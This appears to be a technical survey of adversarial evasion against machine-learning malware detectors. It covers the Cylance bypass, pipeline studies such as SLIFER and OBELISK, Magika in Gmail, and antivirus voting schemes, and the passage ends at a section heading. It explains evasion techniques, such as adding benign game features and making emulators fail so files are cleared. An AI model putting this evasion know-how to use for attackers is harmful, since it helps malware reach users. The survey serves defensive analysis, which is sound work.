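Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Cylance scored a file in two steps. A neural network first calculated a score from 7,000 features of the file. A second mechanism then compared the file with a few dozen reference points, each representing a family of trusted or untrusted programs, and overrode the network's score if the file was close enough to one of them. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added this mechanism as a quick fix for the network's mistakes.

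The researchers thought that imitating a program on the exemption list had little chance of success, because the comparison used thousands of features and some were very hard to change. Instead, they used the list as a clue to the network's biases. One entry was a well-known online game, and they guessed that Cylance had later retrained the network to classify the game correctly. If so, the network might have learned to treat the game's features as strong evidence that a file was harmless. The network did have this bias, and it gave a benign score to malware that had some of those features, although the malicious code was unchanged.

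By Skylight's account, the attack worked through the network's ordinary score, not through the override. In effect, the network had learned its own exemption, which was much easier to match than the official one. Press reports tend to blame the exemption list more directly. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, for example, attributes the network's bias to Cylance's decision to exempt the game. That may be true, but it is an inference about how Cylance trained the network.

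The researchers tested 384 malicious files from online collections. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that the average score rose from −920 to 630 and that about 84% of the files passed as benign. A stronger version of the attack raised the share to 88.54%, or 340 files. WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, went from −1,000 to 545. The researchers also ran altered malware on virtual machines with the product installed, and no other part of the product intervened.

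### Where the company and the researchers disagreed

Skylight called its technique a "universal bypass". BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied three days later that it wasn't universal and affected only one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center (VU#489481), reports that the technique worked on about 85% of malicious files according to Skylight and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. The warning doesn't explain the difference, but points out that an attacker would need little effort either way. "Universal" was an exaggeration, since the product still caught more than a tenth of Skylight's files. But Cylance's description seems less accurate, since the technique worked on half the files in its own tests.

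Skylight and Cylance also disagreed about whether anything checked the network's verdicts. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, told Vice that the product failed because it didn't use signatures or heuristics as a backup. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, said it had both but the AI took precedence. If so, the backup may have made little difference in these tests. The malicious code hadn't changed, so a signature for it would probably still have matched, but the network's benign verdict would have overridden the match. Under an OR rule, a signature match alone would have been enough to flag the file.

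SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Cylance's description of its fix. The company said it added controls to detect manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Ashkenazy had expected a proper fix to be slow. He told Vice that games had been causing false positives, so the bias was "there for a reason", and that removing the bias without bringing back the false positives couldn't be simple. Permeh expected retraining to be quick. It is unclear whether the changes brought back any false alarms.

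Cylance told CERT that it had "fully remediated" the problem. CERT thought that the update should stop the published version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find, but that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". CERT inferred this from successful attacks on similar networks in other fields, such as facial recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files restricts attackers more than in those fields. In September, Skylight reported that the technique still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight couldn't verify this.

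Skylight published its findings without warning Cylance first, saying that the technique wasn't a software vulnerability. It withheld the name of the game, which gave customers some protection while Cylance prepared an update.

### Why trusted features outweighed malicious ones

Harmless features can cancel strong evidence of malice. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by some factor for each feature it finds. If a file's malicious features together multiply the odds by a million, and each feature typical of a certain game halves them, twenty of the game's features are enough to cancel the evidence against the file.

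The mistake is to count them as twenty separate pieces of evidence, because they all come from the same game and finding twenty is hardly more informative than finding one. Cylance's network was more complicated than this, but CERT similarly blames "over-reliance on specific details", and part of the company's fix dealt with features that had too much weight.

Malware cannot work without its malicious code, but it can usually carry harmless material as well. Finding a game's features in a file is evidence that the file contains part of the game, but it could still contain malware.

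### Stricter exemptions and their weaknesses

A vendor can identify each trusted program by an ordinary cryptographic hash, a code that changes completely if any part of the file changes. Malware that borrows features from a listed game would then not match. This would have helped Cylance only if it had relied on the hash alone, without also training the network to favour the game. However, each version of an application has a different hash, so the false alarm can return after every update until somebody adds the new version to the list.

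Exempting everything signed with a publisher's certificate avoids this problem, since publishers usually sign new versions with the same one. But it also exempts any malware signed with that certificate. Microsoft reports that attackers often impersonate legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and names LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies in 2019, as an example of signed malware. Exempting only the certificates of a few known publishers would be safer than trusting every valid one, but an attacker who steals one of those publishers' signing keys could still use the exemption.

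Another option is to limit how much trusted features can raise a file's score. Suppose Cylance had classified files below zero as malicious and capped the total effect of trusted features at 500 points. The 384 files averaged −920 before the attack, and no score can be below −1,000, so at most 16% of them can have scored −500 or higher. The cap would therefore have kept at least 84% flagged, whereas about 84% evaded detection in Skylight's first test. However, a legitimate program that scored −700 would also remain flagged, and vendors most want to remove false alarms of this kind. A larger cap would remove more of them but let more malware through.

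An exemption can also apply to one detector and leave the others running. According to Microsoft's *Configure and validate exclusions based on file extension and folder location*, antivirus exclusions apply to scans and real-time protection but not to all of Defender for Endpoint's capabilities. Malware that matches an exclusion could therefore still trigger an alert from another detector. This protects customers only if the remaining detectors recognise the malware in time. Those detectors may also raise false alarms about the exempt program.

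Microsoft had begun using a different defence, monotonic models, in late 2018. In these models, an extra feature can raise a file's malicious score but never lower it, so adding harmless material doesn't help an attacker. Microsoft mentions the attack that used game features and calls monotonic models key to preventing it. They detect less malware overall than ordinary models, so Microsoft runs them alongside the others and combines the results. One of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else catches. However, the guarantee covers only the model's own score, and added features may still change the final verdict if the system that combines the scores can override the model.

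*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) proposes the same constraint for records of a running program's behaviour, and Kaspersky uses it in a neural network that examines such records. The constraint means new activity can never lower the suspicion score, which prevents the dilution that led Rhode and colleagues to reject averaging over a process's whole history. But a benign program's score can't fall either, however long the program runs without doing harm.

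A monotonic model also can't learn that a game's features make a file less suspicious. If it mistakes the game for malware, the vendor has to either reduce the weight of the features that caused the alarm, which may lose detections, or exempt the game outside the model. Exempting the game's files by hash would be safer than exempting any file that resembles them, provided the vendor adds new hashes when the game is updated.

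## Experiments on whole malware detection pipelines: SLIFER and OBELISK

Antivirus companies publish too little about their products for outsiders to measure how much malware each stage clears as benign. A group of researchers, most of them in Genoa and Cagliari, therefore built its own pipelines from public components. The first, SLIFER, examines a file until a detector raises an alarm. A later one, OBELISK, has versions with and without an early exit for files judged benign, so comparing them shows how much the exit reduces detection when attackers alter their malware.

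### SLIFER stops at the first alarm

Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024), in *SLIFER*, chain four detectors for Windows program files:

1. About 2,700 public signatures.
2. MalConv, the network that Echelon uses as its first tier.
3. Boosted decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. They use an older version of the features in EMBER2024.
4. Nebula, a neural network that reads a record of what the program does in an emulator, which imitates Windows in software.

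A malicious verdict from any of the four detectors is final, while a file judged benign goes to the next detector. SLIFER therefore follows the OR rule and can't classify a file as benign before it reaches Nebula. The table gives results for 17,500 malicious and 10,000 benign files. If a detector can't analyse a file, the file is counted as benign.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Files with a failed analysis |
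|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 34% | 0.89% | None |
| MalConv | 74% | 4.8% | None |
| Decision trees | 75% | 0.28% | 0.04% |
| Nebula | 41% | 0.78% | 45% |
| SLIFER without Nebula | 88% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| SLIFER | 89% | 6.4% | 20% |

SLIFER's false positive rate is close to 6.75%, the sum of the four detectors' separate rates, as expected from an OR rule. Its detection rate is lower than the separate rates suggest, since it misses 11% of malware but would miss only 2.5% if the four detectors missed malware independently. The clearest example is Nebula, which catches 41% of malware on its own but only about a twelfth of what the other three miss, so adding it raises detection by about one percentage point. It helps most with keyloggers, which record what someone types, where it raises detection from 43% to 52%.

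Ponte and colleagues conclude that SLIFER outperforms its individual components, but it raises 23 times as many false alarms as the decision trees. For a fairer comparison, they used half of the data to adjust all the thresholds, aiming for the same false positive rate. On the other half, the trees alone detected 95% of malware with a false positive rate of 7.1%, while SLIFER detected 92% with a rate of 6.1%. The three extra detectors therefore seem to add little against ordinary malware.

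SLIFER takes about 0.2 seconds on average to examine a malicious file and 6.3 seconds to examine a benign one, because a benign file goes through the emulator unless an earlier detector raises a false alarm.

### Files that the emulator can't run

Academic tests usually discard files that a detector can't analyse, but a product has to give some verdict on them. When one of SLIFER's detectors can't analyse a file, the file moves on to the next. If the last detector can't analyse it, SLIFER clears the file. Signatures and MalConv never fail, so every file gets some examination. In practice, the files cleared this way are those that the first three detectors didn't flag and the emulator couldn't run.

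| Verdict when analysis fails | Newer files: detection rate | Newer files: false positive rate | Older files: detection rate | Older files: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 89% | 6.4% | 94% | 4.1% |
| Malicious | 96% | 26% | 97% | 38% |

The newer set is the one in the previous table, and its malware dates from 2022. The older set has about 5,000 malicious files from before 2018 and 3,446 benign ones.

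Ponte and colleagues recommend treating failures as benign, and the data support this for ordinary files. In the earlier example of a million launches a day, treating failures as malicious would add about 200,000 false alarms. In the newer set, the choice of verdict affects about 20% of benign files and 7% of malicious ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.36, so a failure makes a file less likely to be malicious. But a failure is much weaker evidence that a file is benign than a successful examination with no alarm, which occurs for about 74% of benign files and 4% of malicious ones, a ratio of about 0.05.

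These ratios come from malware whose developers had no reason to make this emulator fail. An attacker could exploit the rule at the last stage by writing malware that evades the first three detectors and crashes the emulator. It would be labelled benign even if Nebula would have classified its behaviour as malicious. A good deal of malware already escapes this way, presumably by accident, including 29% of the keyloggers and 16% of the droppers (programs that install other malware).

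Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could be harmful in real use. They suggest leaving the verdict on such files to a group of models that, like MalConv, can't fail to analyze a file, or clearing a file only when such a model is sufficiently certain that it is benign. Running the files in a full virtual machine should also fail less often than emulation, but it takes longer, and a fifth of all benign files is a lot to run.

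### Which stage stopped the altered malware

The researchers also tested SLIFER on malware altered to fool the decision trees. They used two forms of GAMMA, an existing attack that adds material from harmless programs to a malicious file without changing the malicious code. Section injection adds the material as new sections of the program, while padding appends it at the end. From 1,000 samples that the trees detected, section injection produced 388 files that fooled them and padding produced 469.

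| Version of SLIFER | Section injection: detection rate | Padding: detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 86% | 87% |
| Without Nebula | 76% | 80% |
| Without signatures | 71% | 77% |

About 54 of the 388 files and 61 of the 469 evaded the whole pipeline, or 5% to 6% of the original 1,000 samples. The extra detectors made a large difference here, although they had contributed very little against ordinary malware. An OR rule should behave this way when an attack targets only one detector.

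Signatures contributed more than Nebula, which is odd because Nebula examines behaviour and neither alteration is meant to change what the malware does when it runs. The explanation is that the added material often matched signatures itself. One signature matched because a piece of descriptive data that normally appears once in a program now appeared many times. Others matched traces of tools that malware developers use but that some harmless programs use too. In one case, the supposedly harmless program that the added material came from seems to have been malware. After section injection, 20 samples that had previously matched no signature matched one.

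The alterations also disabled some signatures. To prevent false alarms, certain signatures apply only to files below a set size, so each acts as an AND rule that requires both matching content and a small enough file. The added material took some files over the limit, and two padded samples that had previously matched a signature escaped the signature stage this way.

Nebula's scores could change even when the malicious code stayed the same, because the emulator returned different values each time some programs requested, for example, the time or their own file name. Emulator failures also accounted for half of the section-injected files that escaped SLIFER. The injection doesn't seem to have caused these failures, since the emulator failed on about 35% of the same samples before it and 34% after it. SLIFER's last stage treats a file as benign when emulation fails, so attackers who had targeted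 only the decision trees benefited without trying to.

### Training each stage on what reaches it

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) studied a shorter pipeline of signatures followed by one static model in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*. The model never has to classify files that match a signature, so they tried leaving those files out of its training data. They also left out known Windows files, which an exemption list would clear.

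At a false positive rate of about 1%, the resulting pipeline performed about as well as a model trained on everything, and sometimes better. Its false positive rate could not go much lower, because the signatures alone flagged about 0.9% of benign files and the model could not reverse those detections.

The pipeline was also harder to evade by section injection than a model alone. The added material again triggered signatures, in one case unpredictably. One signature had an exception for a harmless program that reports usage data. Fragments of that program, copied into malware, no longer satisfied the exception, so the signature matched. An attacker who had first checked the whole program against the signatures would have found no match.

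Ponte and colleagues compared a pipeline that had signatures with models that had none, so the pipeline's greater robustness may come entirely from the signatures, not from training its model on less data. Their next experiment varied the training data and kept the signatures in every version.

### OBELISK and its adjustable benign exit

*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes OBELISK, a pipeline with three stages: signatures, boosted decision trees and Nebula. To avoid the floor on false alarms, the researchers kept only the 236 signatures that flagged no benign file in the training data. They also added an exemption list of 2,648 Windows files, identified by their exact hashes.

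The decision trees estimate the probability p that a file is malicious. In most versions of OBELISK, a single number δ then determines what happens:

- If p ≤ δ, OBELISK clears the file.
- If p ≥ 1 − δ, OBELISK flags it.
- Otherwise, the program runs in the emulator and Nebula decides.

This is the same kind of uncertainty band as Propedeutica's, but much wider. In the experiments, δ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.037. Even at the largest value, the trees could clear a file only if its estimated probability of being malicious was 3.7% or less, compared with just under 30% in Propedeutica.

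| Version | Can the trees clear a file? | Files used to train the trees | Reports used to train Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|
| STND | No | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV1 | Yes, if p ≤ δ | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV2 | Yes, if p ≤ δ | 79,319 | 67,611 |
| OBV3 | Yes, if p ≤ δ | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461 |

STND ("standard") has one threshold on the trees' score. It labels files above the threshold malicious and sends all others to Nebula, as in SLIFER. OBV2 trains the trees only on files that the signatures and the exemption list leave undecided. OBV3 also trains Nebula only on files in the uncertainty band, so a larger δ leaves fewer files to train it on. STND has one configuration and the last three versions have 12 each, one for each value of δ, which makes 37 in total.

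The test set had 17,495 malicious files from April 2022, covering seven types of malware, and 19,809 benign files. For each configuration, the researchers adjusted the last stage to bring the overall false positive rate as close as possible to 1%.

### The price of having no early exit

STND took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the other configurations. Almost half of the test files were malicious, and an early stage usually flagged those without running the emulator. The gap would be larger in ordinary use, where nearly all files are benign and need emulation, which takes about 8 seconds each. Emulating a million new files a day would keep more than 90 computers busy around the clock if each ran one program at a time.

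A benign exit avoids most of this work because the trees alone decided about 80% of the test set in the versions that had one. The most heavily filtered configuration, OBV3 with δ = 0.037, still detected about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. It was also the quickest to train. At 8.1 seconds each, emulating enough programs for 3,373 reports would take less than eight hours, compared with more than six days for 67,611 reports.

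Sending more files to Nebula made detection worse. Ponte and colleagues attribute this to Nebula making the final decision on every file it receives, despite being less accurate than the trees. With δ = 0.0001, a file that the trees rate as 99% likely to be malicious still falls in the band, and Nebula can label it benign, which discards strong evidence from the better detector. A weighted sum of the two scores, as in the earlier example, might avoid this, but OBELISK uses the trees' score only to decide where a file goes next.

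On these results alone, the exit looks like an excellent bargain, since it saves most of the computation and loses little detection.

### Four levels of attacker knowledge

The researchers then altered 700 of the malicious test files, 100 of each type, using section injection and padding. They assumed four levels of attacker knowledge. Attackers who didn't know the real static model used a public one instead.

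| What the attacker knows | What the researchers tuned the alterations against | Attacks stopped by signatures in STND |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about OBELISK | A public static model | About 75% |
| The signatures | The signatures and a public static model | About 25% |
| The static model | OBELISK's own static model | About 75% |
| Both | The signatures and OBELISK's static model | About 25% |

The researchers counted a sample as a successful evasion if any altered version of it escaped a configuration. They therefore measured the worst case at each level of attacker knowledge, as if the attacker always picked an alteration that worked.

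Signatures were an effective defence only while they stayed secret. Once attackers could check their alterations against the signatures, the share of attacks that signatures stopped fell by two-thirds, to 25%. Not all of the remaining attacks succeeded, because later stages could still stop them. Products often store signatures on customers' machines, where attackers can extract them. SLIFER's results probably overstate how much protection signatures give, because nobody in that experiment tried to avoid triggering them.

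STND was the most robust version at almost every level of attacker knowledge, and it tied with others when the attacker knew only the static model. OBV1 and OBV2 came next, with intermediate values of δ, and OBV3 was the least robust. Training the stages on less data therefore didn't make OBELISK harder to evade, which supports the view that signatures explained the earlier result.

### How wide the exit should be

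With δ = 0.037, some of the altered malware got past OBV3 by fooling the decision trees alone. This is the weakness expected from the union of blind spots, and it appeared in a configuration that caught 96% of ordinary malware. The attackers did not know δ, so instead of targeting the exit, they tried to get below the score at which the trees would flag 1% of benign files in another data set. An attacker who knew δ could target the exit directly.

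However, OBV1 and OBV2 were most robust with δ at about 0.003 or 0.005, and OBV3 with δ at about 0.003, rather than with the narrowest possible exit. With δ at about 0.003, OBV3's detection rate under attack was on average less than 10% below STND's.

An intermediate δ likely works best because δ sets both thresholds. When δ is very small, the trees clear almost no files, but they also flag very few, because a file needs a score of at least 0.9999 to be flagged. Altered malware that still looks very suspicious then goes to Nebula, which often clears it. When δ is large, the trees flag more of the altered malware outright but also clear more of it.

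If this explanation is right, a designer could do better by setting the two thresholds separately, with a low score for clearing a file and a moderate one for flagging it. STND is close to that design because it has an ordinary threshold for flagging and none for clearing. The 37 configurations include no intermediate design, so it is unclear how much of its robustness STND would keep if it also had a low threshold for clearing files.

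How much removing the exit helps also depends on how many attacks the next stage can catch. Nebula contributed little against altered malware even when the researchers trained it on all the reports. When they trained it on only 3,373 reports, in a configuration that also had a wide exit, it stopped virtually none of the attacks that had passed the first two stages.

Altered malware that failed to evade detection could still slow OBELISK down. The altered files were larger, so extracting their features took longer, and those that fell into the uncertainty band needed emulation. A benign exit therefore saves less time under attack, when the extra examination is also most useful. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could deliberately overload the last stage.

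They recommend STND if detection matters more than speed, OBV3 with δ at about 0.003 if there is no dominant constraint, and OBV1 with the same δ for organisations with plenty of computing power for training. OBV1 seems best for a commercial product because it is fast in use and nearly as robust as STND. Its main disadvantage is its long training time, but a vendor trains a model far less often than its customers use it.

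### Attacks that the experiments left out

All of these attacks altered files but did not change the malware's behaviour. The researchers found no stable public tool for attacking detectors that examine behaviour, so they didn't test how easily an attacker could fool Nebula. They also tuned their attacks against the first two stages at most, because tuning against the whole pipeline would have meant waiting for the emulator after every change. An attacker who did wait would do at least as well, so the measured robustness is an upper limit.

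OBELISK's evaluation also leaves out files that the pipeline couldn't analyse, so its 96% detection rate applies only to the files it could. This keeps the comparison between configurations simple, but it removes the benign exit that mattered so much in SLIFER. Emulation produced a usable report for only 78,084 of the 100,212 training files, and a real product would have to decide what to do with the rest. All the malware dates from 2022, and the test malware is only three months newer than the training malware, so the results provide little evidence of how well the stages would keep working as malware changes.

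Gmail's malware detection pipeline uses a model called Magika to identify a file's type, and then sends the file to a detector that specialises in that type. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify its type in 90% of cases. Gmail then sent the file to an unsuitable detector, and the researchers could send malware through the service.

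If only the right specialist can recognise a piece of malware, detection requires Magika to choose that specialist and the specialist to label the file malicious. Magika can therefore cause a missed detection even though it never labels anything benign. Running every specialist on every file would remove the dependence on Magika, but it would take more computation and combine all the specialists' false alarms. Nasr and colleagues instead made Magika harder to fool. An attacker with considerable resources had to change 50 bytes to fool the new version in just 20% of cases. Google has deployed this version in Gmail.

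### Later stages get the hardest files

Even without an attacker, later stages perform worse than separate tests suggest. EMBER2024 can be used to measure this for static models, because Joyce and colleagues included a "challenge set" of malicious files that no antivirus product detected at first. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the set has 6,315 files and that the model's detection rate is substantially lower on them than on the ordinary test files.

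Kaya and colleagues had a similar collection for behavioural models. Their records from real machines covered about 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs that the vendor's earlier stages could not classify. Of the malicious test samples in this collection, 23.8% belonged to no known family, compared with 4.8% in the public collections researchers usually use. A model trained on records from real machines caught 24% of the samples from no known family and 57% of the other malicious samples.

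The benign programs were also hard to classify. Microsoft was the most common publisher, and almost all its files were updates for Windows Defender. These updates make sensitive changes to a computer, as malware does, and the model gave them scores about two and a half times the benign average. It scored malware higher than a Defender update only about 63% of the time, compared with 87.5% for benign programs in general. This matters for the AND rule because it suggests that benign programs that look suspicious at an early stage also tend to look suspicious at a later one.

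Harder files explain only part of the drop in detection, and differences between sandboxes and real computers seem to explain the rest. In one sandbox, 9% of the training samples left traces involving a particular file name, and all of those samples were malware. The name apparently came from software already installed in that sandbox. In the records from real computers, it appeared only with benign programs. A model trained on these sandbox traces can therefore learn to treat the sandbox's own software as a sign of malware.

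Models also learned to treat a very short record as a sign of malware, because many malicious programs stop when they detect a sandbox. This improved results in sandbox tests but was useless on real computers. OBELISK's developers trained and tested Nebula in the same emulator, so its results may also be a poor guide to how well it would recognise behaviour on customers' machines.

Training on more realistic data helps, even with far fewer examples. Models trained on about 500 malicious programs recorded on real machines caught 49% of malware, while those trained on 46,400 from a sandbox caught 17%. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware families in the sandbox data to match what reaches the last stage, the rate rose from 17% to 20%. Giving every family equal weight lowered it slightly. Training a model for its place in the pipeline can therefore be useful, although OBV3 shows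 that doing so by discarding most of the examples is risky. With further changes to training, the model trained on sandbox data reached about 22% and the one trained on data from real machines about 52%.

Kaya and colleagues recommend testing pipelines as a whole. In their example, static stages detect 95% of malware and behavioural stages detect 80% of the remainder, so the pipeline detects 99%. With the 49% they measured instead of 80%, it would detect about 97.5%. A vendor who relied on the 95% that behavioural models achieve in sandbox tests would expect the pipeline to miss 0.25% of malware, but it would miss about ten times as much.

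## Antivirus engines that vote, and what disagreement reveals

A system with many detectors can require any number of votes between one (the OR rule) and all of them (the AND rule). In principle, a threshold in between can produce both fewer false positives and fewer misses than a single detector. Suppose ten independent detectors each catch 90% of malware with a false positive rate of 1%. If three votes are enough to flag a file, the false positive rate falls to about 0.011%, and the system misses fewer than one malicious file in a million. Real antivirus engines (the parts of antivirus products that label files) fall far short of these rates because they often make the same mistakes.

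### CloudAV and its ten engines

In *CloudAV*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) moved virus scanning from individual computers to a central service, which they ran on a university campus for more than six months. A small program on each computer sends every new program file to the service, where ten antivirus engines examine it in parallel. An administrator decides how many engines must flag a file before the service treats it as unsafe.

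The service rarely had to run its ten engines, because people mostly start the same programs again and again. In one group of 50 machines, users launched programs about 20,500 times a day, but only 217 different ones. The service could reuse an earlier verdict about 99.8% of the time, so it didn't need a benign exit to save computation.

The researchers compared thresholds using 7,220 malware samples collected over a year and 12 harmless files that at least one engine had flagged, including printer drivers and password recovery tools.

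| Votes required | False alarms remaining, of 12 | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 5 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 6.1% |

Requiring four votes removed all 12 false alarms and lowered the detection rate by less than four percentage points. With a sample of only 12, though, as many as about 22% of such files could still get four votes. All 12 were also already known to be false alarms, so they can't be used to estimate a false positive rate.

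The detection figures are more reliable, and they show how much the engines' misses overlap. The average engine caught about 83% of the samples. If ten engines with that detection rate had missed samples independently, about 0.002% of the malware would have received fewer than three votes, but 4.8% did.

Extra votes probably cost more with new malware, which fewer engines recognise. Oberheide and colleagues don't break down the vote thresholds by age, but some of their other figures allow an estimate. Among samples less than a week old, all ten engines together caught 94.4%, and an average set of nine caught 94.0%. Removing an engine loses a sample only if no other engine detects it, so the average loss is a tenth of the share that exactly one engine detects. That share must be about 4%, and a rule requiring two votes would miss all of it. Over the whole year, the second vote cost only 1.4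 percentage points. (The estimate is rough, because the collection grew by only about 20 samples a day.)

A voting rule also makes the system wait for more vendors to react. When Oberheide and colleagues replayed a year of updates to McAfee's engine, the samples it eventually detected had been in circulation for an average of 48 days by the time it did. If the rule requires three votes, computers stay exposed until a third vendor detects the malware. The researchers reduce the harm by keeping every file and scanning it again after updates, which at least shows which machines ran the malware.

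### Fixed vote counts and majorities

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012), in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, compared voting rules on more engines. They used 1,599 malware samples caught in 2008 by honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attacks. Their system submitted each sample every day for up to 30 days to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many vendors' engines. They dropped six of the 32 engines for missing more than 10% of the submissions. They then tried every combination of the other 26 and counted those that missed no sample on any day.

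| Engines in the combination | Perfect if one vote is enough | Perfect if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 52% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 87% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 97% | 5.2% |
| 9 | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| 15 | 100% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 100% | 0% |

Adding engines hardly helps under the majority rule, because the number of votes required grows with them. If the rule always requires two votes, each new engine is another chance to reach two. In this data, about eight engines were enough for 90% of the combinations to be perfect when two votes were required, compared with five or six when one was required. As a rule of thumb, Bishop and colleagues suggest adding two engines for every extra vote required.

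Majority voting looks better when judged by average detection rather than perfect detection. On average, trios in which two engines had to agree missed about a fifth as much malware as single engines did, while pairs in which either engine's vote was enough missed about a tenth as much as single engines.

All the samples were malicious, so the study can't show how many false alarms the additional engines would add. If each engine had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, requiring two votes from three engines would give a combined rate of 0.03%, and requiring two from eight would give 0.27%. That is nine times as many false alarms, though still fewer than a single engine raises. The larger group is also much harder to evade, because an attacker has to fool seven of the eight engines instead of two of the three.

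The engines' misses overlapped here too. On at least one day, 14 of the 26 engines missed the same sample. If each engine had independently missed 10% of submissions, which is more than any of them did, the chance of this happening anywhere in the data would have been about one in a thousand. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper on the same data, also mentions many cases in which an engine detected a sample and later stopped detecting it. The researchers suspect that vendors had deleted signatures. A file with just enough votes to be flagged today may therefore pass next week.

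### Harmless files that several detectors flag

In the CloudAV test, two or more engines agreed on five of the 12 false alarms. If the ten engines had each flagged a random 1% of harmless files, two or more would have agreed on only about one false alarm in 22. The sample may exaggerate the overlap, since people are more likely to notice and report a file that several engines flag.

In one example of such overlap on the campus network, several engines flagged PsExec, a legitimate tool for running commands on other computers, after an administrator used it for ordinary work. Intruders also use PsExec, and the engines were probably all reacting to that fact, so their agreement was weak evidence that this particular use was malicious.

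A test by the antivirus vendor SentinelOne has much larger numbers. *Measuring the Usefulness of Multiple Models* describes three models trained on about 1.7 million programs, roughly half of them malicious. Two of the models, a random forest and "extra trees", combine many decision trees, and the third is a small neural network.

| Models that must agree | False alarms | Malicious files detected |
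|---|---|---|
| Random forest alone | 3,928 | 769,043 |
| Random forest and extra trees | 2,784 | 767,333 |
| All three | 2,558 | 757,880 |

Requiring all three models to agree removed only 35% of the forest's false alarms. If the errors had been independent, about two false alarms would have remained. The extra trees model flagged about 0.5% of all benign files, but 71% of those the forest had wrongly flagged. One would expect this overlap because all three models used the same 1,000 features, so combining them added no new evidence. Some of the 2,558 files might also be mislabeled malware, in which case the models classified them correctly.

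Adding the neural network as a third voter removed 226 false alarms but lost 9,453 detections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the base rate. In the earlier example of a million launches a day, 10 of them malicious, the same rates would mean about 266 fewer false alarms a day and one lost detection every nine days. SentinelOne doesn't test whether a stricter threshold for the forest alone would have done better, and it warns that its other safeguards may already prevent many of the same false alarms.

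### Votes that copy other votes

Engines can also agree because one vendor follows another. VirusTotal shares the files it receives with all participating vendors, and Bishop and colleagues give this as one reason the engines' results depend on one another. Sharing files helps vendors detect more malware, but if a vendor adds a signature mainly because a competitor flagged the file, its vote repeats the competitor's judgement.

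A small amount of copying does a lot of damage. Suppose that engine B copies a share c of engine A's alarms and judges the other files independently, with detection rate d and false positive rate f. Once A has flagged a file, a vote from B multiplies the odds that the file is malicious by

(c + (1 − c) × d) / (c + (1 − c) × f)

If engine B has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and votes independently of engine A, its alarm multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by 90. If B copies a tenth of A's alarms, the factor falls to about 8, and if it copies half of them, to about 1.9. If B copies all of them, its vote adds no evidence. Nearly all of the drop comes from B repeating false alarms it would otherwise have rejected, so the detection rate barely matters.

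When several engines copy another's verdict, a single mistake can pass the five-vote threshold of *EMBER2024* without anyone re-examining the file. Joyce and colleagues count only votes from products with no known ties to one another, but votes from a vendor that quietly copies its competitors can still count.

The number of engines matters as well as the number of votes. If each engine independently flags 1% of benign files, about 0.07% of benign files would get at least five votes from 70 engines, which is about as many as *EMBER2024* relies on. With ten engines, only about one in 40 million would. A threshold that works for a small group can therefore be too low for a large one, and a fixed threshold becomes easier for benign files to reach as a scanning service adds engines.

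*EMBER2024* discards files with one to four votes. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes files that engines disagree about, so a detector may look better on the remaining files than it would in use. The disagreement may also be useful information.

### "Uncertain" as a third verdict

Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, use disagreement to recognise malware that someone has altered to evade detection. They work with random forests, in which each decision tree votes on whether a file is malicious. A conventional forest flags the file if more than half of the trees do. Smutz and Stavrou instead measure how far the trees agree:

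agreement = 2 × |v − 0.5|

Here v is the share of trees that vote "malicious". Agreement is 1 if the vote is unanimous and 0 if it is evenly split. If agreement is below 0.5, meaning that between 25% and 75% of the trees vote "malicious", the verdict is "uncertain".

The method relies on each tree having learned from a different random selection of files and features. Most trees classify a file the same way if it resembles the training data, but they extrapolate differently if it doesn't. Malware altered to look harmless is often unlike the training data, because it combines features of malicious and benign files in ways that neither group normally does.

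Their main test used PDFrate, a public detector of malicious PDF documents that examines 202 features of a document's structure and metadata. Its "Contagio" version was trained on 10,000 documents that anyone can look up, and its "University" version was trained on more than 100,000, whose exact selection is secret. The researchers ran both versions on 100,000 documents from a real network, 273 of them malicious.

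| Version and documents | Benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio, harmless | 98,076 | 1,611 | 40 |
| Contagio, malicious | 0 | 19 | 254 |
| University, harmless | 99,217 | 455 | 55 |
| University, malicious | 0 | 0 | 273 |

With a conventional threshold of 50%, the University version would have raised 150 false alarms. The uncertain verdict cut these to 55 without losing any malware detections, but left 455 documents undecided, all of them harmless. On ordinary traffic, then, investigating the undecided documents would have found no malware, and the verdict's value depends on what it catches when somebody tries to evade the detector.

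### How many altered documents it caught

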